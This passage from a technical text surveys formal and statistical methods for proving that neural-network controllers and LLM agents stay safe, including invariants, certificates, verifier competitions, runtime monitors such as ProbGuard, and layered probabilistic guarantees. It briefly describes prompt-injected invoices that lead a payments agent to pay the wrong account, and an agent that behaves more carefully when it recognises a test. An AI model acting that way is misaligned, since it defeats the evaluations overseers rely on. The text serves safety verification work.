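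The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections by infusion because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model also assumes that measurements are exact and that its constants stay the same throughout treatment. The Rocq proof holds for any suitable constants, but Marabou has to check the network again for each new set. Marabou's check covers only white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Healthy people often have lower counts, so a patient who recovers may fall below this range, and nothing has been proved about the network there.

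Rocq does not check Marabou's result, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the guarantee. A network that never gives any drug would also satisfy $\psi$. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they built it only to show that a trained network can meet the specification.

### Deriving the property from an existing proof

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives a general form of this method, called VerSAILLE. One of its examples is a car following another at distance $p$ and closing at speed $v$. The cars must not collide, so $p$ must stay above 0. Like $s\le 100$ in the payments example, $p>0$ is not inductive, because a car one metre behind and closing at 20 metres per second satisfies this condition but is about to crash. A suitable invariant has to account for braking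 distance.

VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, which specifies the safe actions in each state without choosing among them. In the example, the car may always brake as hard as possible. It may keep a constant speed if the gap and speed meet one condition, and choose another acceleration within its limits if they meet a second. The first step is to prove that a car that stays within the envelope never crashes, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion.

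From that proof, VerSAILLE automatically derives a formula $G$ for the actions that the envelope allows. A network verifier then has to prove the policy lemma, $I(\sigma)\Rightarrow G(\sigma,\pi(\sigma))$. If it succeeds, the car is safe under the network's control for trips of any length. The verifier can ignore states outside the invariant, such as those after a crash.

The derived formulas often contain polynomials, which most network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which splits each polynomial query into linear ones and uses exact reasoning where the linear approximation might be wrong. On a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, they proved that the network was safe for an unlimited time in some scenarios and found it unsafe in others.

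A failed proof can still be useful, because Mosaic lists all the regions where the network breaks the condition. A designer can retrain the network on those regions or hand control to something else there. Exact lists take a long time to compute. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft network, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. The faster result can guide retraining, but it does not show that the network is safe everywhere else.

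### Bounding a network's outputs

A verifier has to prove the policy lemma for infinitely many inputs. The simplest approach is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a function such as $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$ to every entry. If every entry of $x$ lies between the corresponding entries of $l$ and $u$, then

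$$W^+l+W^-u+b\ \le\ Wx+b\ \le\ W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and replaces the rest with 0, and $W^-$ does the same for the negative ones. Since relu never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both limits gives valid limits for the layer's output.

We can prove that the final limits are correct by structural induction over the layers. A network with no layers returns its input, which is within its limits by assumption. Suppose the limits are correct for some network. If we add one more layer, that layer's input is within the computed limits by the induction hypothesis, so the inequality above guarantees that its output is within the new limits.

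The limits are correct but can be very loose. For example, a network with two neurons that computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ always outputs 0. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so interval propagation only limits the difference to $[-1,1]$, because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same input. Tracking $s$ and $\mathrm{sum}(P)$ separately failed to prove the spending cap for the same reason.

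Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron with straight lines in $x$ instead of fixed numbers. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ equals $x$, so the difference is $x-x=0$. If $x$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, relu has a bend at 0 and no single line fits it, but

$$\tfrac{x}{2}\ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(x)\ \le\ \tfrac{x+1}{2}.$$

These lines bound the difference to $[-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}]$, which is tighter than $[-1,1]$ but still not exact. Any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid lower line here. A slope of 0 would give $[-1,1]$ again, so modern verifiers search for good slopes.

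### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, if $x\le 0$ then both neurons output 0, and if $x\ge 0$ then both output $x$. The difference is 0 either way, so two cases give an exact proof.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds for a case, and if the bounds prove the property, that case is finished. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, it stops. Otherwise it splits the case in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming that a neuron's ReLU is active (output equals input) in one case and inactive (output is 0) in the other.

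Once the verifier has fixed each of the $n$ ReLU neurons as active or inactive, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy to solve, but there can be up to $2^n$ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that postpones trying both cases for a neuron. It first solves the linear part of the problem, and the bounds it derives often show that a neuron can only be active or only inactive. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its use on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Checking every combination for one of these networks would mean about $2\times10^{90}$ cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that Reluplex can still take exponential time in the worst case.

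Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Part of the reason is that relu networks can encode logic puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes

$$1-\mathrm{relu}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The sum $\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12-x)$ equals ½ only at 0 and 1 if $x$ is in $[0,1]$, so a condition on outputs can also force the inputs to be 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

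Many practical cases are much easier. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a vehicle controller with 500 ReLU neurons. In the first pass over its possible states, only seven of these neurons could be either active or inactive, leaving at most 128 combinations.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The benchmarks include the collision-avoidance networks, a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

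These sizes can be misleading, because a typical property of an image classifier covers only one picture and small changes to it, which is a tiny part of the possible inputs. A policy lemma, however, has to hold throughout the invariant, as $\psi$ does for every concentration from zero to the limit.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that triggers it.

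Even that can be hard to settle, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In previous years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof. For a real policy, it is safer to prove the property with some margin, so that a rounding error cannot break it.

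The competition also adopted a new format for properties that allows nonlinear conditions and several networks at once. If more verifiers support this format, methods like VerSAILLE may need fewer workarounds.

### Following a network over many steps

If nobody has found an invariant, a verifier can instead track the states the system could reach, step by step. It starts with a set $\hat X_0$ that contains every possible starting state. From each $\hat X_t$ it computes a set $\hat X_{t+1}$ that contains every state reachable in one more step. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

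Each set is an over-approximation, and the next step starts from all of it, including states that no run can reach. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier turns its computed set the same way, then encloses the result in an upright square. Each enclosure makes the sides $\sqrt2$ times longer. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed one has sides 16 times as long. Eventually the computed set is likely to include a bad state, even if the system is safe.

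The method can sometimes prove safety for all time. If $\hat X_{t+1}$ lies entirely inside $\hat X_0\cup\cdots\cup\hat X_t$, that union is an inductive invariant. But the sets often grow too quickly for this to happen, so most results hold only up to a fixed horizon.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems in which a network controls a moving system. It certified six of the eight whose specifications are true. Some of the results, from a workstation with an ordinary graphics card, were:

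| System | Numbers in the state | Hidden neurons | Steps | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 105.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Inconclusive |

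None of the other five tools certified the quadrotor or the docking problem either. The two navigation networks are the same size, but CLIPPER certified the robustly trained one about eight times faster than the other, and CORA, another tool in the comparison, certified it about 36 times faster. Designers can therefore make verification easier by training a network robustly, as well as by keeping it small.

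The 50 steps of cruise control cover five seconds of driving. Teuber and colleagues object that a guarantee that covers only seconds is often not enough, since a car must be safe for the whole trip. The certified systems also move in discrete steps that only approximate the continuous motion of a real vehicle.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives a guarantee for all time in a system that moves continuously. It is a function $h$ on states such that every state with $h(x)\ge 0$ is acceptable and no run can leave that set. "$h(x)\ge 0$" therefore plays the part of the inductive invariant $J$. Continuous motion has no next step, so the proof needs a replacement for the induction step. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, Nagumo's theorem supplies one that concerns only the boundary of the set. If the system moves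 according to $\dot x=F(x,\pi(x))$ and $h$ is smooth, with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, the condition is

$$h(x)=0\ \Longrightarrow\ \nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,\pi(x))\ge 0.$$

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which $h$ changes, so the condition requires that $h$ is not falling when it reaches 0.

For the car that closes in at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $B$, the function $h(p,v)=p-v^2/(2B)$ is the gap $p$ minus the stopping distance. The gap shrinks at rate $v$, and under full braking the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. With any weaker braking, $h$ falls. The policy lemma for this car is therefore that the network brakes fully whenever $h$ is 0. A network that decides only every tenth of a second needs some extra distance, because the car keeps moving between decisions.

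For complicated systems, researchers also train a network to be the certificate. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network $V$ for a system with discrete steps and then verify that

$$V(x)\le 0\Rightarrow x\text{ is safe}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(x)\le 0\Rightarrow V(x')\le 0,$$

where $x'$ is the next state under a simple backup controller. These are the last line and the induction step of the payments proof. A different, unverified controller can then drive the system. Before each action, software computes the next state and switches to the backup if $V$ would be above 0. By induction, the system stays in the certified set whichever controller acts.

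The verification uses a second network to model how the system moves under the backup controller. The proof assumes that this model is exact throughout the certified set, which is unlikely for a real vehicle. Clement and colleagues reported no safety violations in tests on a small racing car, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) avoid verifying the learned policy. Their quadcopter policy only chooses among controllers already proved safe, so they claim it is safe whatever it learns. But in their proof, each controller preserves a different set, so switching controllers could leave the quadcopter outside the new controller's set. The payments agent had a similar problem when URGENT preserved $s\le 100$ but not $J$.

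### Extracting a readable program

Some researchers replace the network with something easier to verify. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. The tree chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state, so a proof can treat each path through the tree as a case. VIPER collects examples from states that the tree reaches, and gives more weight to those where a wrong action would hurt performance most. For a toy version of Pong, the researchers proved that their tree never loses.

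A proof about a decision tree extracted from a network's policy covers only the tree, so the guarantee applies only if the company uses the tree in place of the network. For example, a tree extracted from the accounts agent's policy might always propose positive amounts and agree with the network on 99.9% of invoices, while the network still proposes −50 for a credit note among the remaining 0.1%.

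In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found a way to keep using the network by extracting a program together with an inductive invariant that the program preserves. The network chooses the actions at run time, but the program takes over whenever the network's action would take the system outside the invariant. Clement and colleagues' backup controller works in the same way. Both are forms of shielding, so the guarantee comes from the run-time check and the verified program, not from any property of the network.

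### Why these methods do not reach large language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The dosing network has about 9,000 weights, while language models have billions. Most language models also use the transformer architecture, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem for policy verification. Attention layers are not piecewise linear, as many verifiers require, and the input can vary in length. α,β-CROWN supports transformers, so the architecture does not rule out verification, but proving a property of a small transformer near one image is still far from proving a policy lemma for an LLM.

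The input is a bigger problem. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{5000}$ forms, too many to check one by one. A verifier can cover infinitely many concentrations with one bound because nearby concentrations produce similar doses. But adding "not" to an invoice can reverse its meaning, so bounds that covered every possible invoice would probably be too loose to prove anything.

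For many properties, nobody knows how to write the lemma as a formula. We can write $\psi$ because it refers to the concentration, which is one of the network's inputs. But a lemma such as "the agent pays only genuine invoices" would need a formula that distinguishes genuine invoices from false ones by their text.

Researchers have found a partial solution to this problem for images. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking benchmark in which a second network replaces the camera. It generates each image from the distance to the obstacle and four other numbers, so "the obstacle is ten metres away" becomes a formal statement about the input. The proof covers only images this network can generate. Even with that restriction, an earlier method left 38.7% of the braking system's states neither proved safe nor shown unsafe. An equivalent for the accounts agent would have to generate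 every text a supplier might send.

Some useful lemmas concern only the output, such as "the model never proposes a negative amount". This lemma is false for most language models if software samples from their full range of outputs. The last layer usually computes probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every possible next token, including a minus sign, a probability above zero. Software can exclude the minus sign when the model writes an amount, but that guard is separate from the model. Without a guard or some other restriction on sampling, one can prove at most that the model is unlikely to propose a negative amount.

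## Bounds on the probability of a violation

A language model that samples its words may propose a negative amount, perhaps at most once in a thousand proposals. A company might therefore settle for the weaker claim that the agent has at most some small probability of exceeding its spending cap over the whole run.

A small chance at each step is not enough for this. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of breaking the cap, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

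$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep the chance of a violation below 1% over a run of 1,000 steps, the chance at each step must be about 0.00001. Adding up the chances for each step gives an upper bound even if the steps are not independent, but a chance of 0.001 per step gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative. If the chance at each step never falls below some fixed positive amount, an agent that runs forever will exceed the cap with probability 1.

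### A certificate that tracks the remaining risk

A supermartingale certificate is a function $B$ that gives every state a number of at least 0, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
B(\sigma)&\ge 1 &&\text{if } \sigma \text{ is unsafe,}\\
\mathbb{E}[B(\sigma')\mid\sigma]&\le B(\sigma) &&\text{if } \sigma \text{ is safe.}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The second condition means that $B$ does not rise on average. The theorem is that the probability of a run from $\sigma_0$ ever becoming unsafe is at most $B(\sigma_0)$.

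Suppose the accounts agent may make 20 payments without a human check and then has to stop. Each payment has at most a 0.001 chance of going to the wrong account, whatever happened before. Let $B$ be 0.001 times the number of unchecked payments left, or 1 once the agent has paid a wrong account. At the start, $B$ is 0.02. After the first payment, it is 1 with probability at most 0.001 and 0.019 otherwise, so its average is at most 0.019981. The same calculation shows that the average doesn't rise with any later payment. After the last payment, $B$ is 1 if the agent has paid a wrong account and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the chance of any wrong payment, which is therefore at most 2%.

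The proof of the theorem is short:

1. Stop the run at its first unsafe state. Let $b_n$ be the value of $B$ after $n$ steps, or at the stop if the run has already stopped.
2. Before the stop, the expected value of $B$ does not rise, and after the stop $B$ stays the same. By induction on $n$, $\mathbb{E}[b_n]\le B(\sigma_0)$.
3. If the run became unsafe within $n$ steps, $b_n$ is at least 1. Otherwise it is at least 0. The average of $b_n$ is therefore at least the probability of becoming unsafe within $n$ steps.
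4. That probability is therefore at most $B(\sigma_0)$ for every $n$. A run that ever becomes unsafe does so after finitely many steps, so the same bound holds for runs of any length.

This is a form of Ville's inequality. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) describes the inequality as the basis of existing bounds for unlimited time.

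If we only need a guarantee for $n$ steps, we can let the expected value of $B$ rise by up to $c$ at each step. Line 2 then bounds the probability of a violation by $B(\sigma_0)+cn$. With $B(\sigma_0)=0.01$, $c=0.00001$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is $0.01+0.01=0.02$. At 99,000 steps it reaches 1 and is useless, since no probability exceeds 1.

The argument closely follows the proof of the spending cap:

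| Part of the proof | Inductive invariant $J$ | Certificate $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $J$ is true in $\sigma_0$ | $B(\sigma_0)$ is small |
| Induction step | Every transition from a state with $J$ leads to a state with $J$ | From every safe state, the average of $B$ over the next states is at most its present value |
| Last line | $J$ implies the cap | $B$ is at least 1 in every state over the cap |
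| Conclusion | No run exceeds the cap | A run exceeds the cap with probability at most $B(\sigma_0)$ |

An inductive invariant $J$ gives a certificate $B$ that is 0 where $J$ is true and 1 elsewhere. Since $B(\sigma_0)=0$, the probability of a violation is 0.

However, the induction step for $B$ usually needs more information than the one for $J$, because it depends on how likely the transitions are as well as which ones are possible. If the inequality holds separately for every action that the policy could propose, it holds for every policy, because a random policy only averages over its proposals. That works when the risk comes from something like an unreliable bank server. In the example, though, the 0.001 is a fact about the policy, and it has to hold in every state, including one in which the agent has just read an attacker's invoice. As with the starred line of the payments proof, nobody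 can yet establish this from an LLM's weights.

### Certificates for trained controllers

For small neural controllers, researchers can train the certificate along with the controller. In an overview of certificates without probabilities, Wang and colleagues recommend learning them when the state has many dimensions, because classical methods require more manual design in that case. In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues trained a policy together with a supermartingale certificate for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. A verifier checked the certificate on a grid of states, with enough margin to cover the states between grid points. The training process then reused the states that failed the check.

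*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains both networks together, for systems with continuous random motion. Its certificates guarantee that the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-1/\beta$, which is 99% when $\beta = 100$. This is the earlier bound on a different scale: if a certificate starts at 1 or less and would have to reach $\beta$ in an unsafe state, dividing it by $\beta$ gives a function $B$ that starts at $1/\beta$ or less.

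Reinforcement learning already computes a function that can sometimes serve as a certificate. A policy's value function $V(\sigma)$ is its expected total reward from $\sigma$, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, $1/(1-\gamma)-V(\sigma)$ is a certificate. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step once it has finished its task. If it is certain to finish in two steps, the certificate is 1.9. It falls to 1 after one step and to 0 when the agent finishes.

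This decreasing quantity proves that the agent finishes with probability 1, which is a liveness property. The safety proof relies on another part of the definition, a set of states that the system never leaves. The theorem assumes that the policy already meets its specification. For a newly trained policy, someone would have to compute the function and check it in every state. Abate and colleagues did this only for a finite grid world.

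All these proofs depend on a model of the noise. If the real noise differs from the model, the certificate may be wrong, which is one reason to keep checking it during use. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses such checking.

### Staying safe forever under unknown noise

Wu and colleagues obtain guarantees without knowing the distribution of the noise. Their systems have the form $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,d_t)$, where $f$ is a known continuous function and $d_t$ is a random disturbance. They assume that:

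- the safe set $X$ is closed and bounded;
- the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution;
- the set $D$ of possible disturbances is known, closed and bounded, and the disturbance has a positive chance of falling arbitrarily near any point in $D$.

Under these conditions, the system has a positive probability of staying in $X$ forever from some starting state if and only if $X$ contains a nonempty closed set $S$ that no disturbance in $D$ can make the system leave. Such a set is an ordinary inductive invariant.

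If $S$ exists, a system that starts in it is certain to stay safe. Conversely, if the system has a positive chance of staying in $X$ forever from some state, then $X$ contains a set that the system leaves with probability 0. To prove this, let $V(x)$ be the chance of staying in $X$ forever from $x$, with $V = 0$ outside $X$. Because $X$ is closed and bounded and $f$ is continuous, $V$ reaches a highest value $m > 0$ at some state in $X$. From such a state, the average of $V$ over the next states is $m$. No next state has a value above $m$, so the next state also has value $m$ with probability 1. The system therefore leaves the set of states with value $m$ with probability 0, so $m$ must be 1.

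The last step is to exclude exits that have probability 0. If some disturbance $d$ took the system out of this set, slightly different disturbances would too, because the set is closed and $f$ is continuous. Together those disturbances have positive probability, which contradicts the previous step.

The theorem can fail if $X$ is unbounded. Suppose an account balance must not go below 0, and each day it rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 1 with probability 0.1. Starting from 0, the balance has an 8/9 chance of never going negative. But no set $S$ exists, because enough falls in a row would take any balance below 0. If the balance also has an upper limit, a long enough run of rises will eventually push the balance above it, so the chance of staying within both limits forever is 0.

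Under these conditions, a positive probability of staying safe forever therefore requires an ordinary invariant. The agent with 20 unchecked payments is much simpler, but it also relies on one, because it stops after the last payment and can then do no more damage.

Wu and colleagues first compute a suitable $S$, for which they need only $f$ and $D$. They then sample disturbances to find other states from which the system is likely to reach $S$ safely. If $\epsilon$ bounds the chance of failure at each step and the system needs at most $K$ steps to reach $S$, the chance of staying safe forever is at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$. This holds with confidence $1-\delta$ if the number of samples $M$ satisfies

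$$M\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+m\right),$$

where $m$ is now the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. For example, $\epsilon=0.03$, $\delta=0.001$ and $m=15$ require 1,461 samples.

In one two-dimensional example, the largest possible $S$ covers 10% of the safe region, and the method certified 87%. A state that needs at most two steps to reach $S$ has at least a 0.94 chance of staying safe forever. This bound falls to 0.63 for states farther away that may need 15 steps. An earlier method from the same group multiplies its bound by 0.97 for every step of the run, so the bound is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

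The researchers tested nine systems with up to six dimensions. Their implementation requires $f$ to be a polynomial, so it does not directly cover a system controlled by a typical neural network. A language-model agent is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because its "disturbances" include whatever people write to it, and those messages are not independent draws from one distribution.

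### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Without a certificate, a company can still estimate the risk by running the agent many times. If the chance of a violation in each run is $p$, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 3{,}000$, this is 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so 3,000 runs with no violation give a 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ of about 0.001.

The bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ runs without a violation, so showing that the violation rate is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. A single violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.0016.

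This calculation requires no knowledge of the model's weights, but it assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the tasks the agent will meet in use. Attackers deliberately break that assumption. Suppose one invoice wording in 10,000 makes the agent pay the wrong account. A test with 3,000 random invoices has only about a 26% chance of including such a wording, but an attacker who finds one can send it every day.

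The bound may also stop holding if the company's work changes. If 5% of next year's invoices are in a foreign currency and the test included none, the test gives no bound for that 5%. Even if the violation rate on the other invoices is still at most 0.001, the bound for all invoices rises to about 0.051. The old bound also doesn't apply if the model changes, so the company has to start the test again.

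Dependence between runs can make a test seem larger than it is. Suppose the 3,000 runs use 30 invoice templates, 100 times each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the template. The test then amounts to 30 independent runs, for which the upper bound is 9.5%.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an agent's run depends on the text before it, so 3,000 steps are not 3,000 independent samples. Their other objection, that the same instructions can produce different plans, does not by itself rule out independence, since independent rolls of a die also differ. If the model is fixed and every run starts afresh on a randomly chosen task, whole runs can be independent even though their steps are not.

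The agent might also recognise invented suppliers or a simulated bank and act more carefully. The 3,000 runs would then measure only how it behaves when it recognises a test, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

### ProbGuard's learned model of an agent

Sampling can also provide a model that predicts violations during a run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Each state records the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen.

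The software counts transitions in recorded runs. If it saw state $i$ lead to state $j$ $n_{ij}$ times out of $n_i$, and $k_i$ transitions from $i$ are possible, it estimates the probability of $j$ as

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Adding 1 gives every possible transition a nonzero probability, even if it never occurred in the data. During a run, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

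This correction has a side effect when the monitor estimates the probability of staying safe forever. If every state could eventually lead to an unsafe one, the estimate is 0. To avoid this, the task needs a safe end state or the calculation needs a time limit.

With enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the household tasks needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The researchers used 30 per task, so their experiments do not have this guarantee, as they acknowledge. Even with enough runs for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the true probability could be 89% when the estimate is 99%.

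The guarantee also assumes that the yes-or-no questions cover everything that affects what happens next. For an accounts agent, the chain might record the total paid and whether an invoice is waiting, but not whether the agent has read a malicious email. Two runs could then be in the same state of the chain but have very different risks of a violation.

The household experiments used GPT-4o mini:

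| Response when the estimate is below $\theta$ | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning seems more useful than stopping the agent for most purposes. At the same threshold, it allowed more unsafe runs, but the agent completed over four times as many tasks. But like MENTOR's advice, a warning does not enforce anything.

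Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor gave some warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At $\theta=0.7$ it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At $\theta=0.3$ it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, which may be too late to avoid a collision.

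### Combining guarantees from several layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose giving an agent three layers of checks. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, which states the probability that its guarantee holds if its assumption holds. For a care robot, the user layer checks that a plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules. The operational layer then checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and the functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check before the robot starts cannot replace all three, because some of the necessary information does not exist yet.

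Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, and let $F_U$, $F_O$ and $F_F$ be the corresponding failures. The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. The simplest bound is

$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge p_U+p_O+p_F-2.$$

The probability that at least one of the three layers fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. If each layer holds with probability 0.9, all three hold with probability at least 0.7.

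They then claim a tighter bound that takes account of layers failing together:

$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge p_U+p_O+p_F-2+\Pr(F_U\cap F_O)+\Pr(F_U\cap F_F)+\Pr(F_O\cap F_F).$$

The formula is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose the layers share a language model that makes all three fail in 10% of runs, and no layer fails otherwise. Each layer then holds with probability 0.9, as does the whole system. But each pair fails together with probability 0.1, so the formula gives $0.7+0.3=1$, which would mean the system is perfectly safe.

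The formula overcounts the runs in which all three layers fail. Subtracting $\Pr(F_U\cap F_O\cap F_F)$ makes it exact. If that probability is unknown, adding only the two largest pairwise terms gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.9 in this example.

Their last formula is also exact:

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=p_U\cdot p_{O\mid U}\cdot p_{F\mid OU},$$

where $p_{O\mid U}$ is the chance that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and $p_{F\mid OU}$ is the chance that the functional guarantee holds given both. But testing the layers separately may not give the right factors. The user layer may pass only permitted plans to the operational layer, but in different proportions from those in the operational layer's own tests.

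The uncertainty in the estimates adds up too. If three separate lower bounds each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are correct can be as low as 85%. If the company instead estimates all three factors from the same complete runs, their product is the fraction of runs in which every guarantee held, which it could have counted directly. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their bounds are goals for certification and cannot yet certify a real agent.

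Separate factors are more useful when a proof can establish the value of one of them. If a guard enforces the spending cap for every policy, the probability that the cap holds is 1, however often the language model makes a mistake. This requires the payment tool to pay the amount the guard approved.

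## Whether the written rules describe what tools really do

A payment tool can exceed the spending cap by paying an amount the guard approved twice over. The proof covers only the transitions that the rules allow, and PAY allows one payment for each approved amount. Whether the real company stays under its cap therefore also depends on how the bank, the network and the tool behave.

### Carrying an invariant from the model to the world

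Let $w$ be the real state of everything the agent can affect, and let $\alpha(w)$ be the model state that describes it. For the payments agent, $\alpha(w)$ is the pair $(s,P)$, where $s$ is the money that has actually left the company's account. Write $w\rightsquigarrow w'$ for a real change. A proof about the model carries over to the world if

$$\alpha(w_0)=\sigma_0\quad\text{and}\quad \forall w,w'.\ \ w\rightsquigarrow w'\ \Longrightarrow\ \alpha(w)\longrightarrow\alpha(w')\ \text{ or }\ \alpha(w)=\alpha(w').$$

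The model is an over-approximation of reality if its starting state correctly describes the real one and every real change either matches a transition of the model or leaves the model's state unchanged.

Suppose every reachable state of the model has property $I$, and take any real run $w_0\rightsquigarrow w_1\rightsquigarrow\cdots$. The model can reach $\alpha(w_0)$, because that is where it starts. If it can reach $\alpha(w_n)$, it can also reach $\alpha(w_{n+1})$, because that is either the same state or one transition away. By induction, every $\alpha(w_n)$ is reachable and so has property $I$.

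The model may also contain transitions that never happen in the real system. These can make the invariant harder to prove, but they can't make the proof wrong. They can, however, make other kinds of result false of the real system. For example, the model may be able to reach a state in which the agent has paid an invoice only by using a transition that the real system lacks.

The function $\alpha$ also has to describe the real facts, not just what the company's ledger records.

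### A payment that goes out twice

Suppose the agent is in state $(60,\{30\})$, with amounts in thousands of dollars, and calls the tool to pay the 30. The bank pays, which takes the real state to $(90,\varnothing)$, but its reply gets lost. After a timeout, the tool resends the request and the bank pays again, which takes the real state to $(120,\varnothing)$.

The model has only APPROVE transitions from $(90,\varnothing)$, and none of them changes $s$. The second payment therefore matches no transition in the model, so the theorem no longer applies, even though every line of the old proof is still correct.

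One repair is to add the missing effect to the model. Let $R$ hold the amounts that the bank has paid but might receive a second request for. PAY now moves $v$ from $P$ to $R$, and a new rule describes the repeat:

$$\frac{v\in R}{(s,\ P,\ R)\longrightarrow(s+v,\ P,\ R\setminus\{v\})}\ \text{REPEAT}$$

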